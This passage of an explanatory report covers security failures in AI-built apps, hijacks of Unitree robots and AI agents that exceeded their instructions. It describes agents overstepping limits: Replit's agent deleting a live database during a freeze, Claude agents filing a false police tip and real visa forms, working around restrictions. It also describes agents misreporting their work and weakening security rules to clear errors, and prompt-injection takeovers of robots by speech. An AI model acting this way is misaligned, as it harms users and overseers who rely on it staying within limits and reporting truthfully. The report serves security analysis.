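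The damage could also have spread beyond Moltbook. SiliconANGLE (2026) warned that the leak could compromise dozens of connected systems that relied on the exposed keys. A thief could also have used the OpenAI keys in the private messages for LLM-jacking.

### A working app with a missing rule

Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database service popular for AI-built apps. When someone opens a page, the code running in their browser requests the posts to display from the database. It sends a key with the request, and any visitor can find that key in the page's code. Supabase designed this key to be public, because it only identifies the app.

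The protection comes from *row-level security*, a set of database rules that control who may read or change each row. One rule might let owners see only the row with their own email address. Moltbook had no such rules, so everyone had an administrator's access to the database.

Suppose the tennis club's membership site has the same flaw. The treasurer logs in, checks her details and looks at next week's matches, and everything works. The site would look the same to her with the rules in place, because its pages request only the data they are supposed to show. She could click every button without seeing another member's phone number. The flaw appears only when someone sends the database a request that none of the pages would send.

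Reading the code might not help her either. Every line may be correct, because the missing rule belongs in the database's settings. A programmer who had used Supabase would know to look there, but the treasurer would have to suspect that such a rule existed before she could ask her coding assistant about it.

### Scans of public apps

Similar flaws had appeared a year earlier in apps made with Lovable, a service that builds websites from written descriptions. Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) reported that these apps often lacked adequate row-level rules. A scan of 1,645 apps from Lovable's showcase found 170, about 10%, whose data people could access without logging in, according to social media posts collected by Intruder. Plushcap's *Lovable Vulnerability Explained*, a summary of a competitor's blog post, also gives the figure of 170. Showcased apps are not a random sample,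 so they could be more or less secure than other Lovable apps.

Lovable disputes that the flaw is its own, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*. That may settle the legal question, but a customer who has never heard of row-level security won't know to use it.

In May 2026 the security firm Red Access published a larger scan of apps made or hosted with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the firm found 380,000 publicly accessible items, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive company data. ("Vibe coding" means having an AI model write software from a description, often without reading the code.) WIRED's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*, instead says that more than 5,000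 apps had almost no protection and that close to 2,000 of these seemed to expose private data.

The lower figure is about 0.5% of the 380,000 items, and the higher is 1.3%. Neither is a failure rate, because many of the items were probably meant to be public and the researchers found apps through ordinary search engines, which do not list everything. Red Access looks for unauthorised AI tools for its customers, so it benefits from alarming results. Base44 said that the owners of two apps had deliberately made them public, and Lovable complained that Red Access had not supplied the addresses Lovable needed to investigate. But Axios confirmed several of the leaks itself, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank.

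### What chat histories add

One of the exposed apps held a retailer's complete logs of its chatbot's conversations with customers, along with the customers' names and contact details. An ordinary breach at a shop exposes information the shop chose to collect, such as addresses and orders, but a chat log also contains whatever else customers typed. For example, a woman who wants to postpone a delivery might explain that she will be in hospital that week and that her house will be empty.

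The shop may not know that it holds this information, and it can't tell her what it has lost without searching the conversations. Unlike a stolen card number, a medical detail can't be replaced once it leaks. Fraudsters can also use the log to write to her about the delivery and sound like the shop.

Chat logs can contain credentials as well. Moltbook's agents sent each other OpenAI keys in messages that seemed private, and Cloudflare's customers pasted passwords into support cases that attackers later stole through Drift. A shop can limit the damage by deleting old conversations, but it then loses the record of promises made to customers through its chatbot.

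### Audits and newer models

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined fewer apps much more closely. They chose 200 at random from 984 web apps that were online, had public code and were at least 90% AI-written. AI agents searched the code for flaws, and two of the researchers checked whether each flaw was exploitable. They confirmed 1,186 flaws, two-thirds of them of high or critical severity, and 91% of the apps had at least one. Fan works at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools and so has little reason to exaggerate their faults.

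More than half of the flaws broke a security rule that the user never mentioned, much as in Moltbook. Another 8% arose when an agent fixed a visible error by weakening a protection. This could easily happen to the treasurer. She won't notice a rule that is too loose, but if one is too strict and the match list disappears, she will complain to the assistant, which may remove the rule.

Totals like these depend on what researchers count. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) confirmed 75 flaws in AI-built web apps, but only 13 were of high or critical severity. Some of the 48 configuration faults came from how the researchers had set up the apps.

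The apps in the audit may not have been built with the latest models, so Deng and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models redo the work that had produced 70 of the flaws. Given a short request of the kind a beginner might write, the middle model, Terra, reproduced the original flaw in 25.7% of runs. The weaker Luna did so in 39.5%, but the stronger Sol did no better than Terra, at 26.2%. Asking for code that was "ready for production" reduced Terra's rate to 11.0%. Detailed technical instructions raised it to 45.7%, perhaps because the agent followed them too literally.

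These rates are for a single flaw, and the typical vulnerable app in the audit had six. If each flaw returned independently, at least one of the six would return about 83% of the time with the short request and about half the time with the better one.

Results were worse in a later test. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) gave six models 450 programming tasks based on 150 real flaws, without mentioning security. Five of the models produced working code in about 90% of the tasks. The best of the six, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25.1%. Alibaba provided computing power, and its model, one of the six tested, helped write the tests but ranked in the middle.

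One sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models improved by more than 15 percentage points, and a fourth barely changed. The reminder did little for tasks that required the model to work out which data to withhold. Without the reminder, the six models succeeded in one of 144 attempts at such tasks. They did much better at preventing memory errors, which a programmer can usually avoid without knowing who will use the app.

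Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases, so their 25% figure is not an estimate of how much everyday AI-written code is secure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared thirteen current models and found that more capable ones generally wrote safer code. In another test based on real projects, leading agents still wrote working but insecure code in about four in ten tasks. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found flaws in about 40% of programs written by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. The newer tasks are much larger, so the similar percentages do not rule out improvement.

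### Whether people do better

People write insecure apps too, as defenders of AI coding point out, and most of these failure rates don't show whether AI or people do worse. Wu and colleagues took their 150 cases from real software that had already contained the security flaw being tested. If people wrote the original code, they failed every case, so a model that succeeds in a quarter of them has not done worse than those programmers.

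Deng and colleagues found faulty access controls in 64% of the apps in their sample, while OWASP, a non-profit that tracks web security flaws, reports them in under 4% of the applications in its data. The researchers warn against comparing the two figures directly because the samples and methods were very different. Much of the gap may come from how thoroughly each group searched for flaws.

In a fairer comparison, which Kadam describes, Perry and colleagues studied people writing code with and without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. But the assistant was far weaker than today's, and there seems to be no matched experiment with the models of 2026, so it is unclear whether a current model writes less secure code than an average programmer.

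For the tennis club, the more useful comparison is with what it would have done without a coding assistant. The treasurer would probably have kept the members' details in a spreadsheet on her laptop. She might have emailed it to the wrong person, but strangers could not have found it with a search engine.

AI can also find flaws. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, AI agents took about 39 minutes of computing time per app. They found 95.7% of the known flaws in a practice app, and two outside experts who reviewed 20 of the real apps found nothing that the agents had missed. The agents also raised many false alarms. Only 1,186 of their 2,125 separate reports passed checking, although another AI agent removed most of the bad ones before the researchers read them.

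How the user asks for a review matters. When Deng and colleagues simply told the agent to review its own changes, the original flaw returned in 23.8% of runs, only slightly less than the 25.7% without a review. Giving the agent a ready-made set of security instructions cut the rate to 11.9%. In about a fifth of the runs that reproduced a flaw, the agent had noted the risk but left the flaw in place, often with a warning or a comment. The treasurer may not understand such a warning, though a programmer might act on it.

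Intruders can run the same searches. They need to find only one serious flaw, while an owner has to understand and fix all of them, preferably before publishing the app.

### What building platforms check

Lovable added a security scan after the 2025 findings. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* reports that Lovable and its competitors have also improved their default settings. But Pluto, which sells security services, still finds wrong or incomplete row-level rules more often than any other flaw in AI-built projects, partly because developers override the defaults.

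It is easy to scan for a missing rule but harder to tell whether an existing rule is right. A rule that lets every logged-in user read every row would pass a simple check, yet it protects nothing if anyone can register. Red Access found apps whose only barrier was a login that accepted any email address.

App stores offer little protection here. Of the 9,041 AI-built apps that Deng and colleagues collected, 96% were web apps, which people can publish without a store. Even for a phone app, a store's reviewers might not notice that a database on another company's servers lacked a rule.

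Platforms could prevent many of the leaks by making new apps private by default. Researchers told Axios that some tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that its users can choose, and can make an app private with one click. They can, but users who expect privacy may not notice that their app is public. If apps were private by default, users who wanted a public site would soon notice that nobody could open it.

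Private settings would not have protected Moltbook, because it had to be open to visitors. A platform could test such a site by creating two test accounts and trying to read one's private data while logged in as the other. Someone would first have to specify which data is private. The tennis club may want members to see each other's match results but not phone numbers, and the treasurer can decide that without reading any code.

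## Humanoid robots that can be taken over: the Unitree findings

Security researchers have repeatedly taken full control of robots made by Unitree, a Chinese company that sells humanoids and robot dogs. Several of their methods work over Bluetooth from nearby, one works by talking to the robot, and one could reach any G1 humanoid connected to the internet. Most of the causes are ordinary security mistakes, like Moltbook's missing database rules. For example, every robot shared the same secret key, and a cloud service didn't check who owned a robot. There is no public record of a criminal attack on a humanoid, so the evidence of danger comes from demonstrations.

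Researchers choose Unitree partly because its robots are cheap and easy to buy. A G1 costs about $20,000, which a university department or two people sharing the cost can afford. Humanoids supplied only to selected customers may have equally serious flaws that no outsider has had the chance to find.

### UniPwn, September 2025

On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a way to take over Unitree's G1 and H1 humanoids and its Go2 and B2 robot dogs. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* calls it, to the magazine's knowledge, the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), one flaw affected all four models because they share the same firmware, the built-in software that runs a device.

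The flaw was in the procedure for connecting a new robot to Wi-Fi. The owner's phone sends the network's name and password to the robot over Bluetooth. Every robot used the same secret key to recognise a legitimate phone, and Makris had published that key in July. The robot also failed to check the network details it received, so a stranger could hide a command in them. Anyone within Bluetooth range, usually a few tens of metres at most, could therefore gain *root* access, or complete control of the robot's computer.

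The published demonstration only restarted a robot. Makris said that an attacker could instead install hidden software that copied data and blocked future updates. An infected robot could also use its own Bluetooth to find and infect others nearby, which makes the flaw *wormable*. IEEE Spectrum reports this spread as a prediction, not a test result.

Unitree handled the report badly. Makris and Finisterre first contacted the company in May, and it stopped replying in July. Nine days after they went public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Makris and Finisterre had also tried to warn Nottinghamshire police in England, who were testing a Go2, but got no answer.

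Owners could do little to secure their robots. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, suggested keeping the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turning off Bluetooth, but added that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which few owners could do.

### A report every 300 seconds

In the same month, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) reported in *Cybersecurity AI* that a G1, even when nobody was attacking it, sent a report to a remote server every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. During a ten-minute recording, each report contained about 4.5 kilobytes of data on the battery, the robot's orientation, the force and temperature at every joint, the services it was running and the load on its computer.

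The study's summary describes the robot as a covert surveillance device. A longer report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), lists audio and visual data among the information sent out, but the shorter paper states that the team could not confirm this from its limited inspection. The G1 has cameras, microphones, a laser scanner and software that can stream video to a cloud service, so it could send such recordings, but whether it did is still unknown.

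The paper reports about 1.03 megabits a second going to the main server during the recording. At that rate the robot would send roughly 77 megabytes in ten minutes, while two or three status reports total less than 15 kilobytes. Either the figure describes a short burst, or almost all of the traffic was something other than the reports. A steady megabit a second is enough for compressed video, but it could also come from a software download or a badly designed connection. A longer recording that identified the traffic would help settle the question.

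The status reports can help a maker spot a failing battery or an overheating joint. They also show when a robot is switched on and how hard it is working, which a factory may not want an outsider to know. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that sending the data without consent breaks European privacy law, and that Chinese law could give the state access to it. In its September statement, Unitree referred only in general terms to "network-related issues".

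Sound and video also travel unencrypted between the G1's components, where anyone on the same local network could pick them up. This may matter more to the robot's owners than the other finding, because a visitor with the office Wi-Fi password might be able to listen to a meeting using the robot, without going through Unitree's servers.

The team also installed its own AI agent for security testing on the G1. From inside the robot, the agent mapped Unitree's servers and prepared attacks on them, but the researchers did not carry these out. Alias Robotics develops this agent, and the paper recommends similar AI systems for defence, so the company has an interest in the conclusion. Still, the experiment shows why a hijacked robot could threaten more than its surroundings. If a company connects the robot to its network, an attacker who controls the robot gains access that the company would normally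 try to block.

### Spoken commands in Shanghai and a cloud flaw at 39C3

In December 2025, researchers at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, took control of a Unitree humanoid by speaking to it. According to press reports, they then used it to take over a second robot that was not connected to the internet, and made a robot knock down a mannequin. The speaker had to be within earshot of the first robot, and the two robots had to be near each other.

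Later that month, at 39C3, the annual congress of the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, researchers described several takeovers of Unitree robots. According to the club's summary of the talk, they used prompt injection on the AI agent inside the robot to gain root access. They also found a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. Unlike UniPwn, that attack worked at any distance. It is unclear when Unitree fixed the flaw.

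Once the robot has turned speech into text, the spoken attack works like the planted email in EchoLeak. A company can block the account that sent an email, but a robot in a shopping centre picks up speech from everyone who walks past. In principle, the voice could also come from a television or a phone on loudspeaker, so the attacker might not have to be present.

A stranger should not be able to gain root access through speech unless the robot's language model can trigger something powerful, such as a program that runs code. If the model could only choose from a fixed list of 20 gestures, a stranger could make the robot wave at the wrong moment but not install software. The robot would be less useful, because its owner could not ask it for anything outside the list. Recognising the owner's voice would help against a passing prankster, but not against someone with a good recording or AI imitation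 of that voice.

Spoken attacks on Unitree robots continued in 2026. At the Black Hat USA security conference in August, presenters demonstrated what they called "kinetic prompt injection" on a Go2 robot dog. The headline of Antipov (2026), *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, describes it as a conversation that led the robot to attack a person. This was also a demonstration, so it shows that words can lead to dangerous movement but not how often a stranger would succeed.

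### The disclosure of August 2026

Olivier Laflamme, an independent researcher, had already found serious flaws in the Go2. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (2026) describes how he and a colleague bought one together and gained lasting control of it in two ways. He then spent about three months on the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid for research and education, and published the results on 27 August.

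Laflamme found two routes to root access on the computer that controls the G1's movement. According to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), one starts in the robot's chatbot service and requires a connection to the robot's own network. The service did not properly check where it stored uploaded files, a mistake programmers have made for decades.

The other route began over Bluetooth and depended on Unitree's cloud. Its design was better than the single key behind UniPwn. A G1 gave its secret key to nearby devices only in encrypted form, and only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it. But the service decrypted the key for anyone logged in to a free Unitree account, without checking that the robot belonged to that account. With the key and a further flaw in the robot's software, Laflamme gained root access from Bluetooth range.

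A hijacked G1 could attack another in the same way. Laflamme tried this on two robots in one room, so the test shows that the attack can pass between robots but gives little evidence of how far it would spread in a warehouse.

Unitree responded much better than it had a year earlier. Laflamme found the cloud flaw in May, and the company added the missing ownership check in July. It paid him $5,000 for reporting the two routes, and he described the cooperation as close to ideal. The check protected every G1 at once because it runs on Unitree's servers. However, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the cloud route remained open to anyone who already had a robot's key. Blocking those people required a change to the robots themselves.

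That change seems to have followed quickly. Unitree released new firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme had not tested it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Each owner still has to install the update, so a robot that a university bought for one project and then stored could keep the old software for years.

Unitree's conduct has improved, but new flaws keep appearing in its robots. In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another one in the Go2, with a severity of 9.4 out of 10. No attacks exploiting it were known.

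### What a body adds

Laflamme's list of what an intruder could do with a G1 includes spying through its cameras and microphones, which is also possible with a hacked laptop. Unlike a laptop, the robot can walk into the next room and turn its cameras towards a document. An intruder could also walk the robot away, and Laflamme said he would be annoyed if someone took his G1 off his campus like this.

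The robot's weight creates other risks, because an intruder with root access could disable collision detection. Laflamme puts the G1 at about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). A robot of that weight walking at 2 metres a second would carry about 82 joules of kinetic energy, roughly as much as a 5.5-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres. In *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, Sabouri (2026) calculates 225 joules for a 50-kilogram robot dog at 3 metres a second and considers that enough to cause severe injury. A person can usually step away from a slow robot, but a small child or a patient in bed may not be able to.

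An attacker might cause an injury without gaining control of a legged robot, by disrupting its communication at the wrong moment so that it falls. Legged robots stay upright only by constantly correcting their balance, between 100 and 1,000 times a second in the robot dogs that Sabouri surveyed. He warns that a delay of 50 milliseconds can make one miss a step on the stairs and fall.

It also makes the robot hard to stop safely. A factory arm's brakes can usually hold it in place when the power is cut, but a humanoid may collapse. If the centre of gravity of a 41-kilogram robot drops by 60 centimetres, the fall releases about 240 joules, roughly three times the energy it had while walking. A person underneath would not absorb all of that energy, but pressing the emergency stop could still do more harm than the behaviour that prompted it. A safer stop would make the robot crouch or sit before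 cutting the power. An intruder with root access might be able to disable that routine, so it should not depend on the computer that runs the chatbot.

Attackers can misuse even a working emergency stop. Researchers found that anyone on the internal Wi-Fi of the Vision 60, a robot dog made by Ghost Robotics for armed forces and security teams, could steer it and trigger the stop without logging in. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026), a record from Spain's national cyber security agency, describes another flaw in the robot that lets an attacker disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

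### Demonstrations and real attacks

Nobody seems to have documented a malicious takeover of a humanoid outside a demonstration. Mayoral-Vilches quotes a survey of humanoid security by Surve and colleagues, who had found no major public attack when they wrote it. In 2026 the security company Rescana published an alert on the flaws Laflamme found, with "active exploitation" in its title, but wrote in the alert that only independent researchers had used them.

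The lack of reports means that there has probably been no spectacular attack, but it doesn't justify the same conclusion about spying. If a hijacked humanoid injured somebody in a shopping centre, people would probably film it, although they might blame a malfunction. An intruder who only listened through the microphones could remain unnoticed for months, because few owners inspect what their robot sends over the network and the hidden software that Makris described would be hard to find.

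Criminals may also have had little reason to try. Humanoids are still rare, and a criminal who wants money can make more from a company's stolen access tokens.

Hackers have already attacked household robots, which are far more common. In May 2024, intruders took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through their speakers. ABC News in Australia interviewed some of the owners. In one case, the intruder also steered the vacuum around a family's home. The vacuums could do little physical damage, but the same access to a 41-kilogram machine would be far more dangerous.

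Attacks may also become easier. IOActive (2026), a security firm that has studied robots for nine years, argues that AI tools have removed the need for specialised knowledge of how robots work. It bases this on a study with Alias Robotics in which an AI agent received only a robot's name and access to it. Both firms sell security work, which gives them an interest in the claim, but Laflamme's experience supports a weaker version of it. According to Paganini, Laflamme used no exotic tools, and his methods would be familiar to people who break into phones and routers.

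### One flaw in a large fleet

A cloud flaw has also exposed a large fleet of robot vacuums. In February 2026 The Verge reported that Sammy Azdoufal had tried to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a games controller, and that the token for his machine also gave him access to about 7,000 others around the world. He could have watched their cameras, listened through their microphones and seen floor plans of their owners' homes. DJI's servers had accepted his valid token without limiting it to his own vacuum. DJI, a Chinese company best known for drones, fixed the flaw that month.

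A similar flaw in Shark vacuums affected even more machines. Each vacuum had a digital certificate for communicating with the maker's cloud service, and anyone who extracted a certificate from one could use it to send commands to others in the same region. A researcher known as tokay0 tested this on two of his own vacuums and took control of the second. This kind of access included the camera on models that had one. In 24 hours he saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of these sent a reply linked to the command feature. Modern Robotics & A.I. stresses that this does not mean anyone hacked 674,000 vacuums. SharkNinja, the maker, fixed the flaw in July 2026.

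The number of robots one flaw exposes depends on where the flaw is. Suppose a company has sold 10,000 identical robots, with 20 at each of 500 sites.

| Location of the shared flaw | Where the attacker has to be | Robots within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth, without spread | Near the robots | Up to 20 |
| Bluetooth, with spread | Near one robot | 20, plus any they later meet |
| Cloud service | Anywhere | All 10,000 that are online |

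If the company doubles its fleet by selling to another 500 sites, one person with a Bluetooth attack can still reach only 20 robots, but the number exposed through the cloud rises to 20,000. If it instead doubles the number of robots at each site, both figures double. Bluetooth flaws are therefore mainly a danger to places with many robots, while a cloud flaw endangers every owner as the company grows.

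How far an infection spreads depends on how many other robots each infected robot meets. If each one infects more than one other on average, the infection keeps growing; if it infects fewer, the infection dies out. In a warehouse where a robot passes 19 others and half of its attempts succeed, a single infection would soon reach nearly all of them. A robot that works alone in a laboratory has no others to infect. The infection moves between sites only when an infected robot travels, such as one that a rental company sends to a different trade fair each week.

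A shared flaw also changes the kind of loss a fleet can suffer. If each of the 10,000 robots independently has a 1% chance of being hijacked in a year, the company should expect about 100 hijackings a year, and more than 150 would be extraordinary. If there is instead a 1% chance each year that somebody finds a flaw that opens all of them, the average is still 100 a year, but in 99 years out of 100 no robots are hijacked, and in the other year the company loses control of its whole fleet. A good repair department could handle 100 hijacked robots a year but not 10,000 in one afternoon, and an insurer could not spread the risk among the owners because they would all claim at the same time.

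The 1% is also unlikely to stay the same as the fleet grows. Finding a flaw takes about as much work for 100 robots as for 10,000, but the larger fleet offers a much larger reward. Suppose, for illustration, that the research costs a criminal $60,000 and each hijacked robot is worth $30. The attack would then be profitable only if it hijacked more than 2,000 robots. The absence of attacks on today's small humanoid fleets is therefore weak evidence that larger ones won't be attacked.

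A separate key for each robot prevents one stolen key from opening the rest. Boston Dynamics, an American maker, uses such keys in its Spot robot dog, according to Sabouri. But a cloud service that holds all the keys can still undo this protection, as the G1's service did when it decrypted keys for strangers. For every request, the service has to check whether the account is allowed to control that particular robot. DJI, SharkNinja and Unitree all got this check wrong in some form.

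The cloud also helps defenders, because companies can fix flaws there without owners having to install anything. Shark did this, and so did Unitree when it added its ownership check for the G1. A flaw in the robot itself takes longer to remove from a fleet. On 2 December 2026, a group of robot security researchers linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched a database of published flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. Of its 255 records on robots, only 127 had confirmed evidence of a fix.

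A maker could avoid cloud flaws by letting owners control their robots locally. Many owners would lose features they want, such as checking on a robot from another city, and the maker would find it harder to send security updates. Local control may still be worthwhile for a hospital or a laboratory.

### Rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union regulates the security of robots wherever they are made. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products that connect to a network or another device. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Under the adopted text, from 11 December 2027 new products must go on sale without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. Manufacturers must also supply security updates for them, normally for at least five years.

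The reporting duty would not have made much difference to UniPwn, because nobody was known to be exploiting it. The rules for 2027 would have been more useful, because they require manufacturers to have a process for receiving reports of flaws and fixing them, so a company could not stop answering researchers. But these rules mostly don't apply to products sold before the deadline, and a G1 bought in 2026 may still be in use in 2030.

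The EU's Machinery Regulation, which deals with physical danger, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires makers to protect safety-related software against tampering and to build control systems that withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks. After UniPwn, a maker can hardly argue that a Bluetooth attack on a humanoid is unforeseeable. Laflamme warned that an intruder could disable collision detection, and the regulation should apply directly to that function.

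The United States has focused on where robots come from. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which authorises wireless devices before companies can sell them, put foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" on its list of security risks. The term covers mobile robots such as humanoids and robot dogs, whatever the producer's nationality, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, notes that the rule names no country but is widely understood to target China. Another law firm, Crowell, says listing effectively bars a product from import and sale unless it gets an exception or approval.

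The rule applies to new models. Unitree told investors that its main existing products remained authorised in the United States but that future ones might not be able to enter the market (Ma, 2026, *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*). Already authorised robots may receive software updates until at least 1 January 2029, according to the official notice quoted in Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*.

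The rule makes more sense as a guard against a foreign government using a maker's normal access to its robots than as a way to fix security flaws. American customers can still buy the models in which researchers found the flaws, but the rule could keep a redesigned successor off the market, however secure it was. Unless the FCC extends the deadline for updates, owners might also be unable to get repairs for flaws found in 2029. The rule also places no security requirements on robots built in the United States.

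### Country of origin or engineering

The flaws look like the result of poor engineering. Ghost Robotics and SharkNinja are American companies, and their products had faults very similar to Unitree's. Ghost Robotics' robot trusted anyone on its network, and SharkNinja's products let one device give orders to the rest. Spot, which uses separate keys, is also American, so country of origin does not distinguish good designs from bad ones. However, Sabouri's comparison relies on public documents, so Spot may have weaknesses that its maker has not disclosed.

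Researchers have probably found more flaws in Unitree's robots than in others because they have looked harder at them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. That praise is hard to accept in full because they do not say which robots make up their industry average, and their comparison credits the G1 with having no built-in secrets, even though a built-in key is one of their main findings. But if researchers who had just broken into the G1 thought other robots were worse, its long list of flaws is poor evidence that Chinese robots are unusually insecure.

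Makris asked whether Unitree had introduced its flaws on purpose or through sloppy work, and considered the two equally bad. Unitree's conduct in 2026 fits sloppiness better, since it fixed Laflamme's cloud flaw in about two months and paid him for finding it. That conduct does not rule out intent, because a company with something to hide would also fix a flaw that had become public. However, it would be strange for a company to deliberately build a backdoor that any hobbyist within Bluetooth range could also use.

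A robot's country of origin matters more for access that requires no security flaw. Any maker that can update its robots remotely can change how they behave, and it may receive data from them every day. A government that can compel the maker could use this access even if the robots had no security flaws. The G1's unexplained traffic makes this a reasonable concern, although none of these studies found a government using a robot to spy. Independent inspection of updates and outgoing data would reduce the risk, as would robots that work without the maker's cloud. A hospital could also buy from a country it trusts, but it would still need to ask whether each robot has its own key and whether the cloud service checks who owns the robot.

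## Agents that exceeded their instructions, and the limits of human approval

An agent can do serious damage without an attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database after its user told it to change nothing. In 2026, agents that Anthropic was testing sent police an invented murder tip and filed visa applications on a real government website. In each case, the agent used access that somebody had given it. Making agents ask a person before they act offers limited protection, because users approve nearly every request from Anthropic's coding agent, and a company with thousands of agents could not hire enough people to check every action.

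### The deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with Replit's agent and posting about it on X. On the ninth day, he reported, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission.

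The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent could still change the live database because Replit did not yet separate development databases from live ones. A live database that rejected the agent's credentials would have enforced the freeze.

Lemkin discovered the loss himself. When he questioned the agent, it said it had panicked. This is weak evidence of the real cause, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards from the text of the conversation, and it can sound plausible whether or not it is true. The agent also told him that Replit could not restore the data, but he tried the restore function and it worked. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, an OpenClaw agent reported that it had deleted a secret that was still in its owner's mailbox. In both cases the owner had to check the system rather than rely on the agent's report.

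Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would separate the two databases automatically and add a mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. Separation barely hinders the agent's work, since an agent rarely needs real customers' records to build an app. But somebody still has to move finished changes into the live database, and a bad change can delete data then too.

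People also delete databases by mistake. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a code-storage company, deleted its main database, and the company lost about six hours of data. Narrower permissions would have prevented Lemkin's loss, which supports the view that the risks from agents are mostly old ones. A worker who ignores a clear order to stop, with no grievance and nothing to gain, is a less familiar risk.

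### A false murder tip and 20 visa applications

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases from tests and from the company's own use of its Claude models. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send information about unsolved killings in Philadelphia, and filled in the form for one of the killings.

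The tip's writer claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, but the page contained no description of a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

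Any list of prohibitions has gaps like this, because its author has to foresee every bad action. A list of permitted actions is safer. If Anthropic had allowed the agent only to read pages and follow links, a program outside the model could have blocked the form. But the test would have covered less, since filling in forms is a large part of what people want web agents to do. A compromise would be to let the agent fill in forms only on practice sites.

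The website had no way to tell that software had written the tip, and it could not easily require proof of identity because it serves anonymous witnesses. Philadelphia police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the agent sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police called the delay unacceptable. The spam filter prevented any harm here, but a tip that got through could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

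Another agent submitted forms on a government website despite an explicit instruction to stop before submitting them. Anthropic did not name the site, but it was apparently the State Department's, since The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026), reported that Anthropic's agents had filled out visa applications there. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports one application in May and 19 in August, none of which the department had processed when the problem came to light. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents turned to the live site after practice versions failed to load.

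As with Lemkin's freeze, the agents were told not to do something that they still had the technical means to do. The department could discard the applications, which were incomplete anyway. But if somebody had noticed the one in May, Anthropic could have prevented the 19 in August.

In other cases, Claude agents exploited a basic software flaw or worked around limits on the data and tools they could use. Anthropic attributes most of its cases to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and gets around a restriction instead of stopping. This is partly a side effect of something users value. Someone who asks an agent to book a table wants it to try another way if the restaurant's page fails to load, but the agent has to tell a broken page from a deliberate barrier.

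Anthropic says the cases it has identified had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for the tip and the visa forms, but it doesn't account for cases nobody has found yet. The company is changing its training to make this behaviour less likely. It has also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches these actions. A White House task force told AI companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately.

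### How often agents go out of scope

Agents have acted outside their intended scope at 65% of companies, according to a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). EMA compiled it for Cequence Security, which sells security software and benefits from worrying results (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). With so few respondents, chance alone could move the figure by about six or seven percentage points either way.

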